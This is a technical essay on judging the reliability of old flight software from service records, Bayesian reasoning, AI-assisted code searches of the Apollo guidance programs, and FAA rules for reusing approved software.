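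Counting the valid hours would have given a useful warning. At about 40 seconds per flight, even 100 Ariane 4 launches would have run the alignment routine in flight for only 67 minutes, and none of that time would have provided evidence about horizontal speeds Ariane 4 never reached. The handbook's questions about operation or environment could have led an assessor to compare the trajectories of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. The board wanted engineers to go further and assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

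### How low a failure rate the hours support

Suppose that a program has run for T valid hours without failing. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ T.

A failure-free service record sets an upper bound on the software's failure rate: the highest rate still reasonably consistent with the record. For example, 100 million failure-free hours support a claim of no more than 3 failures per 100 million hours, though the true rate may be much lower. A claim of no more than one failure per billion hours needs 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate them.

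Showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a given number of hours, on average, takes about 3 times that many hours of operation without a failure. For 99% confidence the multiple is 4.6, according to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). If the software fails once during the period, the multiple for 95% confidence rises from 3 to about 4.7.

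By the same rule, the historical records establish little by themselves. The experimental F-8's 58 hours without a digital failure support an upper bound of about one failure in 19 hours. The Shuttle's 135 flights without a disaster caused by software support a bound of one in 45 flights, and even that is generous because the software changed between flights.

The calculation is simple but relies on strong assumptions. The failure rate must be constant, failures must be independent of one another, and none can go undetected. The inputs must also follow the same distribution in the future as in the past, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If the old users never entered that combination and the new ones occasionally do, the software will fail in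 a way that no amount of earlier use could have predicted.

Hidden dependencies can also invalidate a service record. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with good reception would not have revealed the dependency.

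Hours may not be the right unit. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who offered about 100 million failure-free hours as evidence for an operating system. They argue that one trial of such a system is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, with all its inputs and their timing, and that practically no run repeats. For example, a timing fault delayed the first Shuttle launch. Whether it appeared depended on when the first computer was switched on, so running for a thousand hours after one start-up would have tested for it only once.

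### Why more testing cannot fill the gap

If the service record is too short, engineers might hope to make up the difference in a laboratory. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long this would take. They assumed that a system may have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. These are the expected times until the first failure:

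| Copies on test | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli thought such systems would usually cost too much to test more than ten copies at once.

Reliability growth models do not appear to shorten testing enough to make it practical. With these models, engineers test a program, fix each fault they find, and use the trend to predict the failure rate of the corrected version. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about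 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Testing faster than real time helps only if a system receives inputs slowly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the original target would take about 16 months. But a digital flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so a tester can do little to speed this up.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the problem from the other direction in 1993. They asked what a clean record predicts if the assessor knows nothing else about the software. Treating all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand, the chance that software which has survived T hours will survive another t hours is:

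T ÷ (T + t).

After 10 million failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another million is 91%. The chance falls to 50% for another 10 million hours and to 9% for another 100 million. So past operation is a good guide to a much shorter period of future operation. It can help justify keeping an old aircraft flying for two more years, but it cannot justify putting the same software into a large new fleet.

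### Adding service to earlier evidence

Reviews, tests and analysis already give an assessor some confidence in flight software, so its service record only has to add to that confidence. Bayesian inference represents the earlier confidence as a probability, called the prior, and updates it as evidence arrives.

Regulators differ in how much they rely on statistical evidence. Western civil aviation authorities accept evidence of good development practice alone, but Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks that include statistical testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, note that the nuclear regulator usually asks for these checks on systems with less extreme targets.

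*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) examines a puzzling feature of the aviation approach. Level A software has to meet more objectives than Level C because its failures must be rarer, but the objectives are about correctness and have no direct connection with failure rates. One solution is to treat the extra work as raising the probability that the software contains no fault that matters, and then to test that belief against the software's record in service.

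Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure that no relevant fault exists. If one does exist, the assessor assumes that it causes a failure once in 10 million hours. After T failure-free hours, the belief that the software has no such fault becomes:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−T ÷ 10,000,000)).

This gives about 96% after 10 million hours and 99.5% after 30 million. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected failure rate after 30 million hours is 0.55% of one in 10 million, or about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. That is below one in a billion, after a hundredth of the 3 billion hours that the simple rule requires. The two figures measure slightly different things, but most of the saving comes from what the assessor believed at the start. Other starting beliefs give very different answers:

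| Prior belief that no relevant fault exists | Assumed failure rate if one does | Belief after 10 million hours | Belief after 30 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 million hours | 96% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 1 in 10 million hours | 73% | 95% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million hours | 23% | 69% |
| 90% | 1 in 1 billion hours | 90.1% | 90.3% |

In the last row, the assessor learns almost nothing from 30 million hours of service, because a fault that rare would probably not have appeared in that time even if it existed. The prior therefore needs separate evidence, such as how often similar programs from similar teams later turned out to have serious faults. A 90% prior would have been far too optimistic for the Shuttle's software in January 1986, given the dangerous faults that engineers found soon afterwards.

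### Conservative Bayesian inference

An exact prior is hard to defend. Engineers may have good reason to be 90% confident that a program is free of relevant faults, but they can seldom justify a particular way of dividing the other 10% among possible failure rates. Textbook methods require a complete distribution, so people often choose one for mathematical convenience, which can make software look safer than the evidence warrants.

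Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by requiring only the beliefs that the assessor can justify. It then uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic result.

In the example above, the assessor would keep the 90% but drop the assumption about how often a fault causes a failure. After 10 million failure-free hours, the worst possibility is a fault that causes a failure about once in 10 million hours, because one that caused failures more often would probably have been noticed already, and one that caused them less often would be less dangerous. The original assumption was therefore almost as pessimistic as possible at that point. After 30 million hours, however, the worst possibility is about one failure in 30 million hours, and the highest expected failure rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is more than twice the earlier answer and no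 longer below one in a billion.

The method also shows how much small doubts matter. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a new system whose assessors are 99% sure that its chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per use. If they are wrong, it could be as high as one in a thousand. The upper bound on the expected risk is then:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

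This is 10,000 times worse than the claimed failure rate, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 1% chance that the assessment was wrong. Proving an even lower rate on the same assumptions would therefore hardly help. It would be much more useful to check those assumptions, for example by having someone who understands the vehicle look for missing requirements.

Accident-free service only slowly reduces doubt about a safety claim. In one example, assessors are 80% confident that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 100,000 per mission. They need 1,000 accident-free missions to support an expected risk of 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed risk. Old software may have completed those missions long ago, but this is an advantage only as long as the missions remain relevant.

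### Carrying evidence from an old version to a new one

Some earlier experience remains useful evidence after a correction, though strict rules may treat it as worthless. The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that this discards useful evidence. They ask how much an assessor can learn about version B from failure-free runs of version A, if there are grounds for believing that B is no worse. Their mathematics also covers a single version moved to a new environment.

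An assessor needs to assign a separate probability to the belief that B is no worse than A. If B is A with some known faults removed, the assessor could look at how often corrections in similar projects made matters worse. If B adds an independent safety monitor, the assessor could be very confident, but not certain, that it is no worse.

The benchmark is one system without a predecessor. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that it fails no more than once in 10 billion runs and wants 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 100 million. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 75.5 million failure-free runs, about a quarter of the 300 million that the 3 ÷ T rule requires.

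Salako and colleagues then added evidence from an older version, along with 95% confidence that the new version was no worse. In most of the cases they examined, the older version's record reduced the number of new runs needed once it reached somewhere between about 10 million and 1 billion runs. In one example, a long enough record removed the need for new runs. But with a short record, the assessor needed more new runs than if there had been no older version.

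In three of the cases, confidence in the new version peaked when the old one had completed roughly 460 to 530 million runs, then fell as the old version's record grew. It fell because the method assumes the worst about anything the assessor leaves unspecified. An assessor who is 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one leaves a 5% chance that it is worse. The stated beliefs don't rule out that the old version is nearly perfect while the new one just misses its target, and the method gives this possibility more weight as the old version's record improves.

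The researchers expect readers to object to that possibility, and they treat it as a sign that the assessor may have left out a justified belief. An engineer who can show that a change affects only one routine, for instance, has evidence that the rest of B should behave like A. They also found that the exact level of confidence in the improvement made no difference to the result if it was lower than confidence in each version's original target, so a vague assurance that the new version is "probably better" may add nothing.

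A legacy program's existing service record is most useful when the assessor also has a good change impact analysis, because a newer version may be worse than the one it replaces. With the A320's L104 standard, the remedy for many aircraft was to go back to the previous version.

### The accident record of certified software

Airliner software as a whole has the most impressive service record. Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error, at least among airlines operating to North American and Western European standards, though there had been lesser accidents and incidents. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* makes the weaker claim that no accident has been "solely attributed to software". Levy and Perl repeated the claim in 2026, citing only Rushby's paper, which is older than both 737 MAX crashes.

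Those crashes contradict the claim only if it covers defective requirements, which also played a part in the 1993 Warsaw overrun. DO-178 mainly addresses whether code meets its requirements, so a claim limited to coding errors is a fair test of the standard. But someone deciding whether an aircraft is safe has to count all three accidents.

If 22,000 jets each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 660 million hours in a decade. If software caused no crashes in that time, the 3 ÷ T rule gives an upper bound of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour for all the software on an average jet. With the two 737 MAX crashes included, the observed average would be 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both of these rough figures are well below the 10⁻⁷ per hour allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together, so the industry's record is good.

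But an average can hide a dangerous type. Both 737 MAX crashes happened within two years of the aircraft entering service, when its fleet was still small. Decades of flying by earlier 737s provided no evidence about the function responsible, because those aircraft did not have it. Bishop and colleagues cite the MAX as an example of how badly wrong a pre-service assessment can be. Their 1% stands for this kind of error, which a good record for other certified software would not have revealed.

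It is also unclear how much DO-178 contributed to the airliners' good record. Rushby suggests several other reasons for it. Investigators study every accident and incident, designs change slowly, and a small number of experienced companies build most of the systems. The manufacturers work closely with these suppliers, and engineers approved by the FAA follow each project from inside the company. An old program from a military or space project may have had few of these advantages, so an assessor should not use the airliners' record as evidence that it is safe.

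Software has also prevented crashes. Accidents in which pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground once accounted for half of all aviation deaths. Rushby credits improved ground-proximity warning systems, which depend on software, with largely eliminating such accidents. A count of crashes caused by software leaves out this benefit, which matters when someone proposes to remove or replace an old system because of doubts about its code.

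Crashes are too rare to be the only measure. Aviation Today's *Product Focus Software* (2010) describes a Boeing 777 that made uncommanded manoeuvres before its pilots regained control. The FAA then issued an emergency directive requiring all 777 operators to install upgraded software. Neither this event nor the JetBlue A320's descent in 2025 would appear in a list of crashes. An assessor studying how a particular program has behaved should therefore search incident reports and airworthiness directives as well as the accident record, and include failures from which the crew recovered.

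## Searching old flight code for faults with AI

A service record shows only the faults that some flight triggered. Finding the rest requires searching the code, and AI models now make this practical even for programs that few living engineers can read. In April 2026, JUXT, a British software consultancy that sells this kind of analysis, announced that it had found a fault in the Apollo guidance software. The fault was real, but MIT had documented it in 1970, and JUXT wrongly said that everyone had missed it for 57 years.

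### How JUXT found the fault

*A bug on the dark side of the Moon* (Garner, 2026) describes how Henry Garner, JUXT's chief technology officer, and his colleagues turned 130,000 lines of assembly language into 12,500 lines of specification. They used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, with Allium, JUXT's open-source language for specifying how a program behaves.

The fault was in the code for the inertial measurement unit, a platform that gyroscopes hold steady so that the computer can tell which way the spacecraft is pointing. The platform drifts slowly, and the computer corrects it by sending pulses that "torque" the gyroscopes on each of three axes. Only one routine may do this at a time, so a routine sets a variable called LGYRO as a lock before it torques the gyroscopes. Any other routine that finds LGYRO set sleeps until it is cleared.

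The Allium specification expressed this as two rules about a true-or-false value, gyros_busy. The first rule allows torquing to start only if gyros_busy is false, and starting makes it true. The second requires a caller to sleep if gyros_busy is already true. Neither rule resets it to false, so something else in the program must. Claude looked for that reset on every path the program could take after setting the lock.

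Normally, a routine called STRTGYR2 clears the LGYRO lock once torquing is done on all three axes. Caging the platform is an emergency action that forces its supporting gimbals into a fixed position to protect the gyroscopes. If someone does this during torquing, the program abandons the job and exits through a routine called BADEND, which does not clear the lock. Garner's fix was two more instructions, one to load a zero and one to store it in LGYRO.

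A reader could easily miss the fault in BADEND. Every operation that changes the platform's mode can end there, and BADEND correctly clears the variable they all share. Only torquing uses the LGYRO lock, so the failure to clear it is visible mainly to someone who starts from the lock and follows it forwards.

JUXT derived its specification from the code, and a specification made that way normally repeats the code's mistakes. If Claude had only described BADEND, it would have recorded that the lock stays set. The search worked because the rule that a program must release whatever it acquires came from general programming practice, not the Apollo listing. The method therefore suits faults that break a rule almost any program should obey. It would not reveal a wrong landing equation, because no source outside the Apollo documents gives the correct one.

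A language model can work out from names and comments that a particular word of memory is a lock. An ordinary static analyser needs someone to specify this, because in assembly language a lock looks like any other word. Some readers wondered what the AI had contributed, since ordinary static analysis can also trace paths, but that objection is fair only for the last step. The model's advantage would shrink for a program recovered from rope memory, which preserves the instructions but not the programmers' names or comments.

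### What MIT already knew

Garner posted the article on Hacker News as henrygarner, and Mike Stewart, the guidance-computer restorer, replied the same day. Stewart confirmed that the fault was real but corrected much of the rest of the article.

Testers had found the fault during Level 3 testing of SATANCHE, a late development version of the command module's program. N. Barnert and Phyllis Rye reported it as anomaly L-1D-02 on 19 May 1970, eight months before Apollo 14 flew. Programmers corrected it between Apollo 14 and Apollo 15. Until then, crews had instructions for handling it. In *Luminary ID Program Notes*, Larson (1970) warned that caging the platform during torquing could cause repeated 31202 alarms, the later missions' equivalent of Apollo 11's 1202. The note gave the keystrokes for recovery, which set the variable GCOMPSW to a negative number.

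JUXT's article also described an accident scenario in which Michael Collins is alone in the command module behind the Moon, out of radio contact, while the computer finishes aligning the platform. His elbow knocks the cage switch. When he restarts the alignment program, P52, it hangs without any alarm, and the platform needed to plan the rendezvous with Armstrong and Aldrin is useless.

This could not have happened because, as Stewart pointed out, the computer also clears LGYRO whenever the crew changes program. Starting P52 again would have released the lock before torquing began. The fault also would not have stayed silent if it had persisted, because each new attempt to torque the gyroscopes would have added a job to those already asleep until the computer ran out of space and raised an alarm. The rule in JUXT's own specification that a caller must sleep if the gyroscopes are busy was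 a clue to this, but someone needed to ask what would happen as sleeping callers accumulated.

The proposed repair was also incomplete. JUXT's two instructions would free the lock, LGYRO, but a job that had gone to sleep waiting for it before the caging could stay asleep. MIT's programmers cleared LGYRO and also restructured the code to wake any waiting jobs.

Another reader, posting as croemer, ran the script that JUXT had published to reproduce the fault. The last step was supposed to demonstrate the deadlock in the emulator, but it only printed a description of what would happen. Croemer used AI to write a version that did run the step in the emulator, and added a check that the two-instruction repair worked. The check apparently did not test for jobs left asleep, so it could pass with an incomplete repair.

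Garner revised the article on 8 April, a day after publishing it, and credited Stewart and Ron Burkey, whose volunteers had transcribed the Apollo listings. Garner also replaced "found" and the boast about 57 years with "independently identified", and added notes at the end acknowledging the Apollo 14 instructions and the flaw in the scenario. But the body of the article still contains the scenario and the two-instruction repair. disassociated's *Say nothing to Houston* (2026) quoted the original claim on 9 April, the day after the revision.

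### The second reported fault

People soon confused the JUXT finding with a separate claim about P63, the program that controlled the braking phase of the lunar landing. That claim comes from Smith's *Apollo 11 Guidance Computer*, a post on DEV Community, where programmers publish their own articles. The post describes a team comparing the lunar module's source code with MIT design documents and noticing that a branch in P63 tested a register before an earlier routine had finished updating it.

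The update normally arrived in time, according to Smith. But if an astronaut pressed a key during a period of about 40 milliseconds while P63 was setting up, the interruption could delay the update. The computer would then calculate its attitude corrections from a value about two seconds old. The team reportedly used Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool from the US National Security Agency, to map which routines called which. The team then simulated a keypress during that period. Smith gives a predicted attitude error of 0.3 to 0.8 degrees and a simulated error of 0.4 degrees, which disappeared on the next pass through the calculation.

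The method is sensible, but the post gives readers almost no way to check the result. It includes no lines of code and no simulation script, and it does not name any of the four people who supposedly reviewed the work. It still has unfilled placeholders where links should be.

Smith is wrong to suggest that the 1202 alarm protected Apollo 11 by clearing the old value before the computer could use it. P63 was set up before the engine ignited, and the first 1202 alarm came more than five minutes after ignition. A value that was out of date for two seconds during set-up would have been replaced long before then.

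The Particle.news article *Researchers Uncover Two Dormant Bugs in Apollo Guidance Computer Code* presented both findings as established and previously undocumented. It added no test of its own, so it confirms neither. The P63 report may still describe a real fault, since a timing error of this kind is plausible in a program with interrupts. For now, an assessor should treat the report as a suggestion for a test, which would be cheap to run because the simulator is free.

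### Triage of a reported fault

Old programs often contain odd-looking code that is harmless, and real faults that the original team knew about. Six checks separate these from faults that need action. Applied to the two Apollo reports, they give very different results:

| Check | LGYRO lock | P63 timing |
|---|---|---|
| Which version contains it? | Both spacecraft's programs, Apollo 11 to 14 | "Luminary 099", with no revision given |
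| Does it occur when the program runs? | Yes, on an emulator | Smith reports a simulation but no way to repeat it |
| Could a real flight reach it? | Rarely, and any change of program clears the lock | Only with a keypress in a 40-millisecond window |
| Did the original team know? | Yes, and crews had a recovery procedure | Smith says not, but does not list the records searched |
| How serious is it? | Repeated alarms and software restarts | A brief attitude error, if the report is right |
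| What did the search leave out? | Faults other than unreleased resources | Unknown |

"The Apollo 11 code" can mean more than one program, even for a single spacecraft. The Virtual AGC Project's *Source Code* for Luminary 99 Revision 0 is a volunteer reconstruction of a release that did not fly. Shortly before the mission, engineers found a fault that had been present since at least Apollo 10, and they replaced Revision 0 with Revision 1. A finding in "Luminary 099" might therefore be about code that Apollo 11 never carried.

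The Virtual AGC Project's *Source Code* for Apollo 14's lunar module is also a reconstruction, based on copies of related programs. An early version of JUXT's article stated that volunteers had confirmed the recovered source byte for byte against original rope memory. Stewart replied that they had done this only for parts of some programs, never for a complete one. This matters less for the LGYRO fault, because the anomaly report describes it independently. For a finding that no old record mentions, the assessor should note whether the source came from a printed listing, a memory module or a reconstruction, and check the suspect lines against any other surviving copy.

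JUXT's script only printed its deadlock step, which is a good reason to inspect every test an AI model writes, particularly the lines that report success. The result should come from the emulated computer's memory. For LGYRO, the test should read the variable after a normal torquing run, when it should be zero, and again after a caging, when the fault would leave it nonzero. The normal run matters because a script that always prints "lock still set" would appear to prove the fault. The same test can then try a second torquing job and check whether it sleeps.

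An emulator can confirm what the instructions do, but it may not reproduce the hardware. This was not a problem for LGYRO, because its fault lies wholly in the program's logic. It would matter much more for a report involving a radar or the exact timing of an interrupt, and P63 is partly such a case.

**Reachability.** Garner wrote the accident scenario by following one plausible sequence of crew actions from the fault. To judge whether a flight can reach a fault, an engineer also has to work backwards and look for anything that would prevent or undo it. Here, the search should have covered every instruction that writes to LGYRO, including those in the code for starting programs, because any of them might release the lock.

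A wider search can also reveal dangers that the first report missed. Larson's note describes a second trigger, coarse align, a mode in which the computer quickly moves the platform to an approximate position. It also mentions a "remote chance" of the alarms occurring during powered flight if the platform went into gimbal lock, meaning two of its gimbals had lined up and it could no longer hold its orientation. This is more worrying than the hypothetical case of Collins's elbow, because repeated restarts are worst while an engine is firing.

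The surviving accounts are not fully consistent. Garner's revised article states that any restart would clear LGYRO. If so, it is unclear why Larson expected the alarms to recur, since each one restarted the software. Perhaps the platform stayed in the condition that caused the bad exit, so each new attempt at torquing set the lock again. That would explain the recovery procedure, because GCOMPSW apparently controlled the automatic correction for gyroscope drift, and turning it off would stop the attempts. Running that case on the emulator could settle the question.

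Burkey warned JUXT that a fault left in the Apollo code had not necessarily gone unnoticed. *Re-release of LUMINARY 1C* (McCoy, 1969) provides a close parallel. After a command to move the landing radar's antenna, the program left a variable in the wrong state until the crew changed program. MIT knew of the fault before Apollo 13, judged that it would probably not occur on the flight, and scheduled the correction for the next release. Larson's notes for that release list it among the problems removed.

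If a modern tool found the radar fault in Apollo 13's program, the fault would be real but already known, and the person reporting it might well propose a repair that MIT had already made. McCoy's memo also shows that MIT did not correct every fault because a change could introduce a new one. Adding a single instruction to an earlier revision had created a fault that could destroy data during an aborted landing, which was serious enough for MIT to issue a new revision.

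Records of a fault may not use the names in the code. Larson's note on the gyroscope problem describes caging, torquing and alarm 31202, which the crew would see, but does not mention LGYRO or BADEND. The anomaly is also numbered in the lunar module's series, although testers found the fault in a command module program. An assessor should therefore search by symptom and crew action as well as by variable name, and include the records of any other program that shared the code. An AI model can help with this reading, provided someone opens the document and checks that it refers to the same version.

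A fault's consequence rating should specify the phase of flight it covers and whether it assumes that the crew will carry out a recovery procedure. For LGYRO during a coasting alignment, the likely result is a failed correction and another attempt. During powered flight, the crew might have to recognise the alarms and key in a memory address by hand. If someone reused the code in an unmanned vehicle, there would be no crew to do this.

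JUXT's published finding concerns shared resources in the software for the inertial platform. Larson's notes describe faults in the same lunar module program that this kind of search would probably miss. A restart during powered flight could make the computer count the same velocity gain twice. Selecting the rendezvous program before the descent would overwrite a number that the landing program later used to weigh its radar readings. Another program could not control the spacecraft's attitude if the command module was more than 566 nautical miles away.

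To find the first of these faults, a tool would have to check what happens when the computer repeats each instruction after a restart. To find the second, it would need to know which programs share memory and in what order a crew might run them. To find the third, it would need the range of distances the mission requires. A search report should list the rules applied, the files covered, the model version, the instructions given to the model and the number of runs, so that a later team can see where to begin.

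### False alarms

One correct finding does not show how often a tool is right. Garner's article does not include a count of the possible faults that Claude raised and the JUXT team rejected, so readers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

The work of triage can vary widely, as results from two older methods show. When Shuttle programmers applied their seven questions to all of PASS, 17 of roughly 35 suspected faults were real. The pattern-searching tool that Stroud described for an industrial control system produced 2,462 findings, of which eight needed action. These figures came from people and a conventional analyser, so they can't be used to predict how a language model would perform.

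The age of the code affects the false-alarm rate even if the tool stays the same. Imagine a program that acquires shared resources in 200 places, two of which contain a path that never releases them. A tool reports 90% of the real faults and wrongly reports 5% of the sound places. On average it will produce:

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct reports, and 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false ones.

If an AI tool finds 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound places, only about 15% of its reports will be correct on an old program with two faults among 200 places. On a new program with 20 faults among 200 places, the same tool would produce 18 correct reports and nine false ones, so 67% would be correct. These figures are invented, but the effect is general. Reviews, tests and years of use remove the faults that are easiest to find, so a mature program has fewer real faults for each place where a tool might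 raise a false alarm. A supplier's success rate on recent commercial code will therefore usually overstate how well the tool would do on an old flight program.

Security researchers can often confirm a memory error by making the program crash. An incorrect unit or a missing requirement in flight code may produce a plausible number and no crash, so someone who understands the vehicle has to decide whether the number is wrong. How often an AI tool finds faults that cause crashes is therefore weak evidence of how often it will find faults like these. Flight assembly language also has unusual instructions and timing, and there is much less of it for a model to learn from than of C or Python.

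### Measuring detection on the program itself

A team with good anomaly records can test an AI tool on the software the team wants to assess. For example, MIT's engineers filed at least 24 anomaly reports against Luminary 1D, the lunar module program for Apollo 14, between May 1970 and January 1971. A team could give the tool the Luminary 1D source code without those reports and count how many of the reported faults it found. The team could then triage the tool's other findings to measure its false-alarm rate.

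Twenty-four faults are enough for a rough estimate of the tool's detection rate. If it found 12, the true rate for faults like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The total would also not show large differences between types of fault. According to one report, a constant for the ascent was 5,509.3 feet per second instead of the specified 5,509.5. No tool could detect this error from the code alone, but one that had the specification could do so easily.

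Apollo has another drawback as a test: its source code, anomaly reports and corrected later releases are public. A model might have been trained on a description of a fault or on the repaired routine. This also weakens the LGYRO result as evidence of what Claude would find in unfamiliar code. There is no sign that JUXT knew of the earlier report, but Claude's training data could still have included it.

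Engineers can avoid the problem by planting new faults in a private copy of the code. They might delete an instruction that releases a lock, change the order of two updates, or alter the units of a constant, then ask colleagues who did not choose the faults to run the tool. The planted faults should resemble ones that escaped detection in similar programmes. Deleting an instruction that releases a lock is simple, but a test made up only of such deletions would make a tool that checks locks look better than it is.

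Known historical faults have the opposite bias, because people found them with the methods of the time. A tool could do well on them and still miss faults that have stayed hidden for 50 years. Results from planted and historical faults are more informative when reported separately than when combined into one score.

### What an empty result is worth

Suppose that engineers think there is a 30% chance that a program contains a serious fault of a particular kind. They run a tool that would detect such a fault with probability d, and it reports nothing. The chance that the fault is present is now:

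0.3 × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − 0.3 × d).

| Chance that the tool would detect the fault | Chance of a fault after an empty result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 0% | 30% |

The value of an empty result therefore depends on how well the tool detects that kind of fault, and is zero if the tool cannot detect it. For example, no search of Apollo 11's code could have revealed the radar electronics' false pulses, because their cause was not in the code. So an assessor has to make the calculation separately for each type of fault, using a detection rate measured for that type. A statement that "the AI found no problems" does not give enough information for this calculation.

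Running the model again can help, since its answers vary from one run to the next, but the runs are not fully independent. If they were, and each had a 60% chance of detecting a fault, three runs would miss it only 6.4% of the time. But a model that lacks the interface document, or misinterprets the same instruction each time, will miss the same fault in every run. Changing the question, supplying another document or having an engineer read the code is likely to add more than a fourth identical run.

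Asking whether any fault remains in a large old program is seldom realistic. The Shuttle's PASS had 300 or more latent faults in January 1986, and a tool able to find 90% of them would have left about 30. If a broad search of a program like that reported nothing, the most likely explanation would be that the tool or its set-up did not work. The team should test this by planting a few faults and running the tool again.

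## Reusing or changing approved software

A search may find a fault worth repairing, or an owner may want to install an old program in a different aircraft. In both cases, someone has to decide how much of the original approval is still valid. For civil aircraft, the FAA sets out a procedure in section 9 of AC 20-115D, the 2017 guidance that also defines legacy software. Applicants may propose another method, but those who use the FAA's must follow every part that applies.

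### The FAA's procedure, one decision at a time

A baseline is a released version of the software together with the life cycle data that support it. The FAA's flow chart comes down to these decisions:

| Decision | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the service history acceptable? | Continue | Plan how to resolve the software's problems, and correct weaknesses in the development process |
| Is the original software level high enough? | Continue | Upgrade the baseline |
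| Will the software change? | Carry out a change impact analysis | Keep the original approval |
| Can the team still use the original plans and tools? | Make the change under the original edition of DO-178 | Update the processes to DO-178C and use them for the change |
| Does the applicant want to claim equivalence with DO-178C? | Upgrade to DO-178C | Keep the original edition |

The applicant checks the software's service history for safety-related difficulties in earlier installations, airworthiness directives, and open problem reports that could affect safety in the new installation. A bad record does not rule the software out, but the applicant has to correct any weakness in the development process before reusing or changing the software, because a process that missed one fault has probably missed others.

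The safety assessment of the new aircraft sets the software level. DO-178 and DO-178A used different grades from today's, so the FAA provides a conversion table. Software developed to DO-178A Level 2, for example, satisfies Levels B, C and D but not Level A.

The FAA used to be stricter about reusing legacy software. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), an order since revised, includes a 2003 chapter on legacy systems that accepted Level 2 software for Levels C, D and E, but for Level B only if further analysis supported it. The old evidence was the same under that chapter's table and the later one, so anyone relying on an earlier ruling should check which table it used.

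If the software level is too low, the applicant has to upgrade the baseline, including the development processes and tool qualification. Software approved under DO-178B can be upgraded under either DO-178B or DO-178C, but anything older has to meet DO-178C. For a program from the early 1980s with no coverage figures, this could mean filling most of the gaps that a gap analysis finds.

An applicant changing the software can still use the edition of DO-178 under which it was originally approved, even the one from 1982. The applicant must have kept the plans, processes and development tools in usable condition, and cannot claim that the software satisfies DO-178C. A further condition covers model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, which few programs of that age use. Whether a new or altered tool needs qualification is a separate question.

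If a team has no process already accepted by the FAA for data files that engineers load separately from the program, it has to create one under DO-178C, even if it otherwise follows the old rules.

EASA's procedure is almost identical, and it was still in the agency's published rules in July 2026. The main difference is in how the two agencies publish their advice on change impact analysis. EASA attaches it to the procedure as guidance material. The FAA gives the advice in nearly the same wording in a separate document, *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which is "not intended as guidance". The FAA still listed that document as active in August 2026.

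### Why unchanged software can keep its approval

If the code, the computer and the software's function are unchanged, the original evidence still describes the software that will fly, because a new edition of DO-178 doesn't change the old test results or how the code behaves. Making the applicant produce that evidence again would be expensive, and any edits made in the process would add risk.

That argument fails if the software will be used differently. The FAA's older order gives the example of an air data computer, which works out speed and altitude from air pressure. Suppose regulators approved it for piston-engined aircraft flying below 14,500 feet, and someone wants to install it in a corporate jet that flies at 50,000 feet. Under the order, the applicant would have to assure the software again under DO-178B, even if the code had not changed.

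The same order allowed applicants to reuse life cycle data only if the software ran on the same type of computer, did the same job, and received inputs of an equivalent type and range. Ariane 5 would have failed the last condition because of its higher horizontal speed.

The current flow chart has no separate decision about operating conditions. Under its first three decisions, the Ariane 5 software could have been judged to have a good service history, an adequate level and no modifications, so the original approval would have stood. The safety assessment of the new vehicle ought to catch a difference in operating conditions, but an assessor would be wise to compare the old and new inputs anyway.

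### How a change impact analysis works

The analyst starts from one exact released version and lists the problem reports that the change will correct and any functions it will add. The next step is to follow the effects of the change outwards. The FAA's older order has the fullest list of what to examine, and these are the main items:

| What the analyst examines | What the analyst needs to find out | Retesting it can lead to |
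|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Which requirements the change alters or relies on | Tests of those requirements |
| Data flow | Which other routines read or write the same data | Tests that pass data between those routines |
| Control flow | Whether routines can now run in a different order or interrupt one another differently | Sequences with interruptions and restarts |
| Timing | Whether every task still finishes on time | Worst-case runs, preferably on the real computer |
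| Memory | Whether the program still fits, with room to spare | Runs at the heaviest load |
| Interfaces | Whether units, ranges and message timing still suit the connected equipment | Tests with that equipment |
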